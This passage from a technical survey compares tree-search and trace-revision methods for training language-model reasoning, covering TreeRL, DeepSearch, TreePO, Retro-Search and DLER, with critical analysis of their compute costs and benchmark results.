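*TreeRL* trained its models on the 30-response trees described earlier (six complete responses with four branches each), while its baseline used 16 independent responses per question. By the rule for matching budgets, each tree should use as many tokens as 6 × (1 + 4/2) = 18 independent responses, and the measured token counts match this estimate almost exactly.

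The trees solved 4.5 percentage points more problems than the 16 independent responses. Independent sampling gained about 7.5 points each time the number of responses doubled, so it would need roughly 24 responses to match the tree. The tree's 30 related responses used as much compute as 18 independent ones, about a quarter less than those 24 would need.

A tree also reveals which steps matter, at no extra generation cost. The value of a step, V(step), is the share of traces through it that end in a right answer, and *TreeRL* gives each step the credit

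[(V(step) − V(root)) + (V(step) − V(previous step))] / √n

where V(root) is the share of right answers in the whole group and n is the number of traces that pass through the step.

In the rectangle problem, suppose that √58 is reached by 40% of all traces, half of those that include "the two sides add up to 10", and both of those that continue with "try 3 and 7". The success rate after that last step is 0.6 above the overall rate and 0.5 above the rate after the previous step. Adding these differences and dividing by √2, because two traces pass through the step, gives it a credit of 0.78. GRPO would give it no more credit than a wasted guess in the same trace. In *TreeRL*'s tests, dropping the comparison with the previous step lowered the average score by 1.3 points, and dropping the division by √n lowered it by 1.9.

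Tree search also increased the training compute, because the model learned from 30 responses per question at every update instead of 16. Training on only 16 of the tree's responses lowered the average by 3.2 points to about 41.3%, just below the baseline. In this experiment, the whole advantage therefore depended on the additional training traces. The tree is still useful if generating text is the main expense, but a developer short of training compute or time would have gained nothing from it.

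Yu and colleagues' rerun of *TreeRL* on smaller models, where it barely beat GRPO with one attempt, points the same way.

### DeepSearch and the training plateau

Wu and colleagues matched GPU-hours, which makes theirs the most demanding comparison for tree search. They started with NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B v2, a small model that had already undergone 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and argued that more of the same training no longer produced worthwhile gains.

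| Further training | Steps | GPU-hours | Average on six maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70 |
| DAPO | 325 | 326 | 61.78 |
| DAPO with a penalty for moving away from the reference model | 785 | 789 | 62.08 |
| The same | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95 |

Their explanation is that the model had nothing left to learn from independent traces, because every attempt at the remaining problems tended to fail. They expected a more systematic search to find some of the missing solutions.

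The middle rows support the idea of a plateau, since more than doubling the training added nothing. But the slowdown is smaller per GPU-hour than per step, because progress per GPU-hour had already been slow. NVIDIA's last 1,000 steps had added 1.6 points for 8,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2 points per thousand GPU-hours, and the longest extension in the table added about 0.17 per thousand.

Wu and colleagues give the model four attempts at each problem and run DeepSearch only on problems with a success rate below 25%. The search proposes eight continuations at a time, in steps of up to 256 tokens. It compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree and picks the most promising, rather than starting every pass at the root. If no branch reaches a right answer, training uses the wrong trace in which the model was most confident, on the theory that confident mistakes most need correcting.

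When the search solves a problem that the model still mostly fails, the program saves the solution. The next time the problem comes up, the model learns from the saved solution and some fresh attempts, without another search.

Even with these optimizations, the trees were slow to build. On a set of extremely hard problems, one tree took about 18 minutes and 190 rounds of expansion. DAPO processed 6.5 times as many training samples as DeepSearch in the same number of GPU-hours. DeepSearch still finished 1.2 points ahead, so each of its samples must have improved the model much more.

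Wu and colleagues also claim that DeepSearch is 72 times as efficient as the NVIDIA model's training. They get that figure by dividing the model's 24,000 GPU-hours by DeepSearch's 330, but DeepSearch started from the finished model, so it needed those 24,000 hours too. The fair comparison is DeepSearch's 1.2-point lead for equal time.

It is uncertain how much of this lead comes from the tree. Wu and colleagues' first, plain version of MCTS lowered the score to 60.27%, below the starting model. Better rules for assigning credit to steps raised it to 62.32%, and the new way of choosing nodes added the last 0.63 points. They measured each version on the same six tests used for the headline result, which tends to favour the final version. They also didn't separate the effect of the tree from the effects of focusing on hard problems and saving solutions, either of which could help a method that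 samples independently.

### TreePO: the same score for less

Tree search would also answer the objection if it reached the same accuracy with less compute. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) designed *TreePO* around the hardware. The model writes in fixed-length segments so that many branches can advance together, and the program adds branches where the model is uncertain and stops unpromising ones early. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that TreePO also uses the tree to assign credit at each level of branching, and otherwise follows DAPO.

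TreePO's method of generating traces used 22% to 43% fewer GPU-hours than independent sampling for the models trained in the paper. For existing models, it cut sampling compute by up to 40% per trace and 35% per token. These figures measure savings in compute, not gains in accuracy at a matched budget.

Zhang and colleagues, who replaced visit counts in MCTS with learned pseudo-counts, cite a 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues in which TreePO performs about as well as GRPO and its variants. They present this as evidence that a tree alone doesn't guarantee better reasoning, which is fair. But if TreePO matches GRPO's scores and keeps even the smaller of its reported savings, then the third objection is backwards in this case, because the tree achieves the same scores with less compute.

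*BRIAR* (2026) similarly compares methods by the GPU-hours each needs to reach a fixed score. The target was 25.1% on AIME 2024, DAPO's final score with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. BRIAR, which also uses trees, reached it in 1,120 GPU-hours, 2.5 times as fast as DAPO and 1.4 times as fast as *TreeRL*. By those figures, *TreeRL* was about 1.8 times as fast as DAPO, even though its trees are slow to generate. Scores on a 30-problem test are noisy, but a factor of 2.5 is large.

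The paper also shows where an ordinary tree wastes effort. Nearly half of *TreeRL*'s new branches (48.5%) started from points where the policy already had more than an 85% chance of success. BRIAR cut that to 13.8%. At the fifth level of the tree, only 7.8% of *TreeRL*'s steps received any credit or blame, compared with 24.6% of BRIAR's. Steps receive neither when the branches all end the same way, because the outcomes then give the model no information about which branch to choose.

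Some tree methods also save compute after training, because the resulting models write shorter answers. With *TreeAdv*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.0% accuracy on Olympiad-level tests, compared with 60.6% for GRPO, and its solutions shrank from about 15,700 tokens to 12,100. *TreeRPO* (2025) reports answers 18% shorter than GRPO's and a gain of 2.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a model that answers millions of questions, these savings could easily outweigh the extra compute used in training.

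### Spending more on harder problems

Search with a fixed tree uses as much compute on a problem the model always solves as on one it never solves. Yu and colleagues (September 2026) tested how much this matters before building their own method. They sorted the MATH training problems into easy, medium and hard sets, and trained a model on each set with GRPO, using 4, 8 or 16 traces per question.

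More traces always raised single-attempt accuracy, though only slightly. Pass@256, which allows 256 attempts per problem, rose with the number of traces when the training problems were hard and fell when they were easy. Yu and colleagues think that extra practice on easy problems makes a model rely too heavily on a few familiar approaches. If so, generating too many traces for easy problems harms the model as well as wasting compute.

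Their method first writes a few complete traces and measures the share that are right, V. The number of branching points in each trace and the number of branches at each point are then both proportional to 1 − V, rounded up. With four initial traces and maximums of four and four, for example, the totals would be:

| Initial traces that are right | Branching points per trace | Branches per point | Total traces |
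|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 3 | 40 |
| 0 of 4 | 4 | 4 | 68 |

Using roughly the same number of generated tokens, this beat GRPO by 1.7 and 1.2 points with one attempt, and by more with many attempts. The extra coverage helped with majority voting, which raised the smaller model's average score by 7.2 points, a larger gain than for any other method tested. Accuracy also kept rising during training, while that of *TreeRL* and another tree method levelled off or declined.

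The token count leaves out the extra passes through an embedding model that measures how much sibling branches differ. The nine preliminary runs all used independent traces, which suggests that giving hard problems a larger share of the budget would also help without a tree. When Yu and colleagues branched at random points but kept the rest of their method, accuracy on MATH with one attempt was 61.5%, practically the same as GRPO's 61.8%. The share of problems solved within eight attempts was still higher than GRPO's, 81.6% against 79.8%. The adaptive budget, the reward for diversity or the tree could each explain that difference.

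### Which problems favour a tree

Ayush Tambde's March 2026 post "Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO" provides some of the clearest evidence that the type of problem matters. On Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used, training with tree search reached 11.3%, compared with 8.4% for plain reinforcement learning. The two methods differed little on school mathematics.

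The structure of the two tasks may explain the difference. Every move in Countdown combines two numbers, so each new branch tests a different calculation. In school mathematics, many branches only reword the same step, and the model often solves the problem on the first attempt. However, both Countdown scores are low, and one puzzle is a narrow basis for a general rule.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, FastMCTS had its largest advantage over rejection sampling on math problems that were hard but not the hardest.

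| Difficulty level | 1 (easiest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: correct traces relative to rejection sampling | 1.06 | 1.51 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 1.44 |
| Chinese: correct traces relative to rejection sampling | 1.10 | 1.83 | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.07 |

This makes sense because, on problems of intermediate difficulty, a few early successes can direct the rest of the search budget. On an easy problem, almost any trace works. On a nearly impossible one, every branch fails, so the search has no successes to guide it back to a good beginning. The real differences may be somewhat smaller, because Li and colleagues defined the levels by how often rejection sampling succeeded. If they used the same samples to define the levels and to compare the methods, some problems landed in the harder levels only because rejection sampling failed on them by chance.

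Trees should also do better when the beginning of a solution takes a lot of work to produce and the difficulty comes late. An AI agent may need many searches or program runs before it reaches the crucial decision, and branching from that point avoids repeating those tool calls as well as regenerating the tokens. If the crucial choice comes in the first few lines, as the choice of approach does in many competition problems, the tree has to branch at the very start. The branches then share almost nothing, so the tree uses as much compute as independent sampling and offers little extra benefit.

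## How retrospective search revises an existing trace

Retrospective search revises finished reasoning traces instead of building solutions from scratch. The main example, Retro-Search by Lu and colleagues, finds the places where the model switched approaches and tests what happens if the model continues with the earlier approach.

### The algorithm

The program needs a question, its known answer, a trace that reached that answer, and a revision model to write the new endings. It splits the trace into thoughts at eleven switch words and phrases, including "but", "wait", "alternatively", "hmm" and "not sure". Within a thought, a blank line marks the start of a new step. The program then works through the trace from the beginning:

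1. It keeps everything up to the end of the first thought, and the revision model continues from there to a final answer. The program blocks the switch words in the next step only.
2. The model writes a second continuation from the same point in the same way.
3. The program gives both continuations a value and picks the better one.
4. If that continuation has a higher value than the existing ending, it replaces the whole ending, including all the later thoughts. Otherwise the existing ending stays.
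5. The program moves to the next thought of the trace as it now stands, and stops when it reaches the last one.

Blocking the words for one step makes the model add at least one more step to its current idea. After that, it can still give up on an idea that isn't working. The word list is crude, since "but" often introduces an ordinary objection instead of a new approach. However, a badly placed cut does little harm, because a new ending replaces the old one only if it is better.

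Lu and colleagues sampled the continuations with fairly high randomness. Less random sampling tended to produce worse students, probably because the training data were less varied.

### The value rule

The value of an ending depends on its answer and its length:

value = 0.9^(steps still to come) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

The program counts the steps that follow the first step of each ending. Suppose the existing ending has 12 steps left, and the revision model writes two alternatives.

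| Ending | Steps still to come | Answer | Value with 0.9 | Value with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 12 | Right | 0.28 | 0.0002 |
| New, A | 7 | Right | 0.48 | 0.008 |
| New, B | 3 | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

A replaces the existing ending. B is the shortest, but its wrong answer rules it out.

The program would make the same decisions with any number between 0 and 1 in place of 0.9, because a shorter correct ending would still get a higher value than a longer one. The formula is therefore equivalent to simply choosing the ending that reaches the right answer in the fewest steps.

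Retro-Search compares only the best continuation with the existing ending, so the discount factor doesn't affect which one it chooses. It could if the program averaged its continuations, as MCTS does. Suppose one continuation is right with two steps to come and the other is wrong. With a discount factor of 0.9, their average is 0.41, above the existing ending's 0.28. With 0.99, the average is 0.49, below the existing ending's 0.89.

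The rule guarantees that a revised trace still ends in the right answer and never has more steps than the original. It can have more tokens, though, because steps vary in length. For example, five steps of 300 tokens would replace seven steps of 100.

### One operation for underthinking and overthinking

Underthinking and overthinking look like opposite faults, but Lu and colleagues argue that both come from starting a new thought unnecessarily.

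In the five-step rectangle trace, the first cut comes after step 2. The existing ending has two more steps after its first, so its value is 0.81. The one-step ending that tries 3 and 7 has a value of 1, so it replaces the existing ending.

Suppose instead that both continuations try 2 and 8, then 1 and 9, and end in wrong answers. The switch to the identity then stays in the trace. The next thought ends at step 4 with √58, just before "Wait, does such a rectangle exist?" If "wait" is blocked, the model can give its answer without this check.

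If an idea can't lead to the answer, the failed attempt and the switch away from it usually both stay in the trace, because the program never edits the text before a cut. A student can still learn from such a trace when to give up on an idea.

Checks are harder to handle. If a check corrected a mistake, removing it will usually lead to a wrong answer, so the program keeps it. But a check looks like wasted steps if the answer was already right, even if a careful solver without the answer key would have wanted it. Because the program evaluates each check with hindsight, the revised data could teach a student to check too little.

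### Who revises the trace, and where revision starts

In self-revision, the same model writes and revises the traces. Lu and colleagues did this with DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. They kept only the traces that reached correct answers and applied the full algorithm to them.

Some of the shortening in self-revision would happen even if blocking the switch words had no effect. If the existing ending and the two new ones are all correct and come from the same model with the same settings, each is equally likely to be the shortest, so there is a two-thirds chance that the shortest is a new one. Part of any improvement may therefore come from sampling again and keeping the shortest result, rather than from staying with an idea for longer.

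The other version uses a weaker model to revise a stronger one's traces. Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model to revise traces by the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. A weaker model can do this because it starts from R1's work up to the cut and only has to finish it. If it fails, R1's ending stays, so a weak reviser will miss some improvements but can't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

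Revising every thought in a long trace takes a lot of compute, even with a 32-billion-parameter model, so this version starts at a random point and leaves everything before it unchanged. If the starting points are spread evenly, the program skips about half of each trace on average.

All of these versions start from right answers, so the program has a correct ending to fall back on, but revision can't add solutions to problems the original model never solved. Failed traces can contain useful beginnings too. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports a test in which a small Qwen model continued its own failed competition solutions from ten evenly spaced points, 16 times from each. In the traces shown, the success rate was high from early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low. A method that revises failures, such as that of Aichberger and colleagues, therefore has to cut the trace before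 the drop.

*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) uses a similar operation during reinforcement learning, to train agents that answer questions by looking up documents. When no attempt in a group gets full marks, the method takes the best one, keeps everything up to the last search that found new evidence, and has the model write the rest again. If the new attempt scores higher, it replaces the worst attempt in the group. The aim is to find missing evidence rather than to shorten a solution that already works.

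### How it differs from similar methods

Lu and colleagues describe Retro-Search as "in the spirit of" MCTS, and both methods use rollouts and check the final answer. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as path revision rather than traditional tree search. Retro-Search builds no tree, gives no bonus to unexplored branches, trains no value model, and passes no rewards back to earlier steps. It keeps one trace at a time and does not return to an ending it has replaced. If it replaces a 12-step ending with a 10-step one, it never tests whether a later cut in the old ending could have led to a 3-step finish.

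A simpler way to get short traces is to sample several and keep the shortest correct one, but this can't combine the good beginning of one trace with the good ending of another. If a solution has ten points where the model makes a needless detour half the time, an average trace has five detours, and the best of eight samples still has about 2.8. Revising a single trace would leave about 1.2 and take around seven partial continuations. This example favours revision because it assumes that every continuation reaches the right answer and that blocking the switch words always prevents the detour.

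Choosing short traces also seems to reduce overthinking more than underthinking. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model mainly on the two shortest correct answers out of four samples per problem. To find out when the model settled on its answer in each trace, Lorup made it state an answer after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Of the reasoning that training eliminated, 86% came after the model had settled on its answer, and the reasoning before that point shrank by only 12%. The shorter reasoning hurt performance on hard problems. When both the original and trained models could reason for up to 80,000 tokens, the trained one solved 25 fewer out of 1,276.

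Deleting text takes even less compute because the model writes nothing new. One method, which *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses as a baseline, cuts a trace soon after its first correct solution. In the rectangle trace, that would remove the final check but leave the early switch away from guessing. Cutting from the middle is riskier because later steps may refer to the deleted text. Step 4 begins "That is 100 − 42", and "that" would refer to nothing if step 3, which introduces the identity, were deleted. *REA-RL* (2025) reports a large loss of accuracy when a model has to answer as soon as it writes its first word of reflection, because models also reflect in the middle of unfinished work. Retro-Search avoids such gaps because the revision model writes each new ending with all the earlier text in its context.

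Gaps in a trace may not matter for training. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* that partial traces were effective training data even after heavy cuts, and that complete traces added only limited benefit. They suggest that a model can fill in the missing steps from what it already knows. If so, a smoothly written ending may improve training less than one might expect.

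Length penalties in reinforcement learning change the model instead of the data. The length reward in Kimi k1.5 compares whole answers, so it doesn't isolate the detour that made an answer long. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only to tokens after the first correct answer. This discourages overthinking but doesn't help when the model dropped a good idea earlier. Retro-Search tests each switch separately and needs no reinforcement learning.

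Two other methods discourage switching while a model answers a question. To reduce underthinking, Wang and colleagues penalised switch words for a set number of tokens at the start of each thought. *SmartSwitch* instead uses a process reward model to score the abandoned thought after a switch. If the score is high enough, the program goes back and inserts a prompt telling the model to explore the idea further. Neither method has an answer key, so the first relies on a general rule and the second on a learned score, whereas Retro-Search can finish the thought and check the result.

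### The three objections again

Retro-Search largely avoids the problem of too many possible next steps because it branches only at switches and tries two continuations at each. For a trace with ten switches, it would write at most 20 continuations, while a full tree with two branches at each switch would have 1,024 endings. But it explores only close to the original trace. It never tries a different opening, because the first cut comes at the end of the first thought. If a much better solution starts another way, Retro-Search can find it only if a continuation happens to switch to it later.

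Retro-Search also avoids estimating the value of an unfinished solution, since it evaluates only finished endings. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such estimates are especially hard for long traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a tree search, one lucky rollout can make a bad branch look good, and the search may then spend many more rollouts on it. If Retro-Search gets a lucky rollout, it keeps that ending, which does reach the right answer.

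The remaining weakness is that nothing checks the reasoning. A preference for short endings could make this worse, because guessing an answer takes fewer steps than deriving it. If the revision model states √58 without justifying it, the program will prefer that ending to a careful three-step derivation.

The compute objection still applies. After self-revision, traces from the 7-billion-parameter model still contained about 33 switch words on average. The program moves forward one thought at a time and samples two continuations for each, so it must have generated roughly 65 continuations per trace. If these averaged half the length of a full trace, revising one trace generated about as much text as sampling 33 independent traces. The program must revise the thoughts within a trace in order, because each decision changes the text that follows, but it can process many traces at once.

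Lu and colleagues considered it impractical to have R1 both write and revise its traces, so they used a smaller model as the reviser and random starting points. They have to make each revised dataset only once, though, as with other data made before training.

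## What retrospective search recovers, and how strong the evidence is

Lu and colleagues tested Retro-Search on 40,000 maths questions from the OpenThoughts dataset. They used two of DeepSeek's distilled models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. R1-distill-7B revised its own traces, and R1-distill-32B revised those of the full DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned student models on either the original or the revised traces and gave them seven maths tests, from the primary-school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024 and 2025. Each student answered every question once with greedy decoding and five times with moderately random sampling.

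In the best-known result, R1-distill-7B improved "by 7.7%" after training on its own revised traces. That is a relative gain in its average score with greedy decoding, which rose from 64.5% to 69.5%. With sampling, its score fell slightly, from 71.0% to 70.6%. Its answers became 31% shorter with greedy decoding and 21% shorter with sampling.

This comparison mixes two changes, because the model also received ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. The paper's appendix reports a control in which the same model trained only on its own unrevised traces and reached 67.7% with greedy decoding and 71.3% with sampling. Plain rejection sampling therefore accounts for 3.2 of the 5.0 points gained under greedy decoding. Revision added the other 1.8 but lowered the sampled score by 0.7 points.

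The table compares original with revised traces for every student. The last two columns show how much shorter the answers became.

| Student | Who wrote the traces | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Greedy length | Sampled length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distill-7B | Itself | 67.7 → 69.5 | 71.3 → 70.6 | −19% | −15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-distill-7B | 49.7 → 51.7 | 55.4 → 55.8 | −23% | −8% |
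| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 | 51.5 → 55.3 | 58.4 → 57.8 | −5% | −9% |
| R1-distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 68.4 → 70.8 | 71.7 → 73.1 | −7% | −9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2 → 74.6 | 75.6 → 77.5 | −4% | −11% |
| R1-distill-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 80.4 → 79.9 | 79.8 → 81.0 | −6% | −14% |

(The last student trained on only 12,000 traces, because more data didn't help it.)

Answers became shorter in all twelve comparisons, so that result is solid. The accuracy result is not solid, because accuracy rose in eight comparisons but fell in four, and only two of the six students improved under both kinds of decoding.

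### Where the accuracy gains come from

The greedy scores are fragile because they rest on one answer per question and three of the seven tests are tiny. After self-revision, R1-distill-7B solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 instead of 7, and those six extra problems account for more than half of its 5.0-point overall gain. It also solved five more AIME 2025 problems than the model trained on unrevised traces, which accounts for more than its entire 1.8-point overall lead over that model. On the other six tests together, its greedy score was slightly worse than that model's.

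Greedy decoding may also exaggerate the benefit of short traces. Before the extra training, R1-distill-7B averaged 23,648 tokens per AIME 2025 problem with greedy decoding and 13,808 with sampling. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many greedy answers probably repeated the same text until they reached it. A model that falls into such loops less often will score higher even if its reasoning is no better.

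The sampled scores are steadier, but most of their gains come from GSM8K, the easiest test. The next table shows sampled GSM8K scores for the four student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and how revision changed their average on the other six tests.

| Student | GSM8K before fine-tuning | After original traces | After revised traces | Effect of revision on the other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
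| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.8 | 77.6 | 87.6 | −2.4 |
| R1-distill-7B | 86.7 | 82.0 | 89.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.4 | 85.4 | 92.6 | +1.0 |
| R1-distill-32B | 92.5 | 83.0 | 94.6 | −0.6 |

Fine-tuning on R1's original traces made every student worse at primary-school maths (GSM8K), and revising the traces reversed most or all of the loss. On harder tests, revision made little difference on average. For example, R1-distill-32B's whole sampled gain came from GSM8K.

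This may reflect less overthinking. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 229 tokens per GSM8K problem before fine-tuning, 1,117 after training on R1's traces and 927 after training on the revised ones. But a ten-point loss on such easy questions is large for a 32-billion-parameter model. Some of it could come from answers in a form the marking program didn't recognise. Lu and colleagues warn that scores can vary significantly with the details of answer checking.

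The paper gives 95% intervals for the sampled scores, such as 75.6 ± 1.3 and 77.5 ± 1.0 for the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Each interval reflects only the variation across five sets of answers from one trained model. A second training run on the same data could also shift the scores, and the paper doesn't show by how much.

The claim of state-of-the-art results needs the same care. R1-distill-32B rose from 77.7% to 81.0% after training on the revised traces, but training on the original traces raised it to 79.8%, nearly two-thirds of that gain.

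### Revision against the shortest of eight

Lu and colleagues also tested the simpler method of keeping the shortest of several samples. They drew eight samples per question from R1-distill-7B and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the ones they kept.

| Training traces | Greedy accuracy | Greedy tokens | Sampled accuracy | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised | 49.7 | 14,365 | 55.4 | 8,959 |
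| Shortest of eight | 50.3 | 12,340 | 54.6 | 8,009 |
| Revised by Retro-Search | 51.7 | 11,050 | 55.8 | 8,263 |

Revision wins by 1.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 with sampling, although under sampling the simpler method gives slightly shorter answers.

The results on the larger tests are more favourable to Retro-Search than these averages. Without the two AIMEs and AMC 2023, the sampled scores on the remaining four tests average 70.6% for students trained on unrevised traces, 66.8% for the shortest of eight and 69.5% for revised traces. Picking the shortest trace made answers on those tests 21% shorter and lowered scores by 3.8 points, while revision made them 12% shorter and lowered scores by 1.2 points. Revision therefore lost less accuracy for each percent of length it saved, which is probably the best evidence in the paper that revising a trace beats selecting a short one. Even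 so, the student trained on unrevised traces was the most accurate on these tests.

Revision also generated about four times as much text as the eight samples did. This figure relies on an estimate, from the paper's averages, of roughly 65 half-length continuations per trace.

Giving the baseline 33 samples too wouldn't necessarily help, because the shortest of 33 would be even shorter, and the model might learn worse habits from it. A more useful control would use the extra text to cover new questions. Larger datasets kept helping in Guha and colleagues' experiments, so four times as many questions could well add more than 1.2 points.

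Another missing control is revision without the ban on switch words, so it is unclear whether the students benefit from less switching between ideas or just from repeated selection for brevity.

### How much of the revision reaches the student

Lu and colleagues also counted switch words in the training data and in the students' own answers. Self-revision cut the count in the data by 62%, from 86 per trace to 33, while the count in answers from the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell by 20%, from 229 to 183. For DeepSeek-R1's traces, the count fell from 35 to 10 in the data and from 80 to 70 in the student's answers.

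Thoughts in the data became longer, from 3.7 steps to 5.3 with self-revision and from 3.8 to 4.9 for R1's traces. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper thinking. Some of the increase is automatic, because Retro-Search suppresses the words that mark where one thought ends and the next begins. The students' thoughts lengthened much less, from 4.7 steps to 5.4 and from 3.0 to 3.2.

Revising R1's traces barely changed where the solution first appears, moving it from 59% to 60% of the way through. It should have moved closer to the end if revision mostly removed needless checks. Revision must instead have shortened the text before and after that point by about the same proportion. About two-fifths of a revised trace still comes after the solution first appears, so plenty of apparent overthinking remains. In self-revised traces, the solution moved further, from 67% to 73%.

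### What the experiments leave out

The evidence for Retro-Search is narrow. All the training questions and all seven tests are in mathematics. The strongest student was a 32-billion-parameter model from early 2025, so the results provide little evidence about whether revision would help a current frontier model, whose traces may have different faults. Lu and colleagues also compared revision only with other ways of preparing fine-tuning data, not with reinforcement learning that penalises length.

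They also revised only traces with right answers. Later work suggests that wrong ones are worth repairing. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compared several ways for a teacher to write traces. In one, the teacher answered each question normally, and if it got the answer wrong, it was shown the right one and updated its reasoning. In another, it saw the right answer from the start and had to explain it. Mixing in repaired or explained traces for questions the teacher had got wrong improved the students, but showing the teacher every answer in advance made them worse. A plausible reason is that a model that is given the answer doesn't have to search for it, so its explanations don't show a student how to search.

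Flawed traces may not always need repair. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) cites earlier findings that they can help a student as they are, and tests whether they can supplement correct traces when those are scarce. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) instead introduces REDIST, which uses supplied evidence to revise the student's own reasoning before training on it. The paper notes that traces a reward model rates more highly can still teach less if they suit the student badly, which is a reason to start from the student's own text. The self-revision version of Retro-Search also does this, whereas in the other version the student learns from a mixture of two other models' writing.

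### Pruning instead of searching

Several groups have instead tried deleting steps, which takes less compute but risks removing ones that matter.

*Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (2025) compared the effects of deleting different kinds of reasoning steps, using DeepSeek's distilled 7- and 8-billion-parameter models as students. Removing verification steps gave the best balance of accuracy and length. Heavily pruning all kinds of steps saved more tokens but lowered accuracy. These results somewhat support Retro-Search's approach, which tends to drop checks that turn out to confirm a right answer. Many of those checks seem to be expendable, at least for small models on maths tests.

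*STOP* (Xu and Zhou, May 2026) had models prune their own traces. The method divides a trace into steps, labels what each one does, arranges them in a tree and cuts the branches that contribute nothing. It reduced generated tokens by 19% to 42% on GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024 while largely preserving accuracy. One of its two models was R1-distill-7B, whose output Retro-Search had shortened by 21% to 31% from the same starting point. Xu and Zhou also found that teacher-guided pruning moved the model much further from its normal way of writing than pruning its own traces did.

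*ChainPrune* (2026) combines pruning with preference training and reports shorter chains on four maths tests and one coding test, with accuracy that matches or exceeds the original model's. If these results hold up, pruning followed by preference training achieves most of the benefits claimed for Retro-Search without searching for new endings.

Even rearranging a trace can help. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) reformatted existing traces into alternating blocks of scratch work and conclusions. Training on them raised accuracy by 3.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and by 8.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are relative gains, so they should be compared with Retro-Search's relative gain of 7.7%, not its absolute gain of 5.0 points. Hiding the scratch work once each conclusion was written saved 85% of the context but lowered scores by an average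 of 8.8%, evidently because the conclusions leave out some of what the model needs later.

### A length limit during reinforcement learning

The most serious competing method came from NVIDIA six months after Retro-Search. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens, which is about the simplest length penalty possible. Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi worked on both papers. *DLER* cites Retro-Search but doesn't use it as a baseline.

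Earlier attempts to limit answer length had reduced accuracy, which Liu, Dong and colleagues traced to the reinforcement learning rather than the limits themselves. At the start of training, nearly half of the questions had all 16 answers score zero, mostly because the answers were too long. Standard GRPO also became unstable because the cut-off made the spread of rewards within each small group noisy. Liu, Dong and colleagues instead normalised rewards across the whole batch, skipped questions where every answer got the same reward, and let the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster. Many of those tokens were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively".

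DLER and Retro-Search both started from R1-distill-7B and used the same sampling settings, so a rough comparison is possible.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, tested by Lu and colleagues | 55.3 | 12,642 | 91.9 | 3,470 |
| After training on its own revised traces | 51.3 | 10,119 | 90.6 | 2,575 |
| After training on R1's revised traces | 58.0 | 11,087 | 91.6 | 3,429 |
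| Starting model, tested by Liu, Dong and colleagues | 55.4 | 13,241 | 93.6 | 3,999 |
| After DLER | 55.6 | 3,230 | 94.2 | 1,634 |

Across five tests, DLER made answers 69% shorter, and accuracy rose on all five, by an average of 1.7 points. No Retro-Search experiment shortened answers by nearly as much. The two papers grade answers slightly differently, which is why their starting scores on MATH disagree, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in length.

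DLER probably didn't need vastly more generation than self-revision. It ran for 450 training steps. If each batch contained 512 questions with 16 answers each, it generated about 3.7 million answers, capped at 4,000 tokens. Self-revision of 40,000 traces with 65 continuations each requires 2.6 million continuations. Both figures are estimates, and they don't include the computation DLER used to update the model at every step.

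Shorter answers save time on a single question, and they also make it faster to sample many answers to the same problem. On AIME 2024, the starting model took 221 seconds to write 16 answers to a problem, and at least one was right for 83.3% of problems. The DLER model matched that 83.3% with 256 answers per problem, which took 85 seconds.

It is less clear whether DLER fixes underthinking. Liu, Dong and colleagues counted the same eleven switch words as Retro-Search. On AIME 2024, the number per answer fell from 207 to 51, but the number of steps also fell, from 461 to 118, so the rate only changed from one switch every 2.2 steps to roughly one every 2.3. The model switches less because it writes less, and on average it stays with an idea for about as long as before. Retro-Search may therefore address a fault that a length limit doesn't, although its accuracy gains are so small that this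 is hard to confirm.

DLER was also less successful with a stronger model. It shortened the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model by 55%, but the AIME 2024 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attributed the drop to the public training questions, which may have been too easy for that model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest weight changes from training, scaled down, to the original model. The resulting model's answers were still 46% shorter than the original's.

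### Editing traces while the model learns

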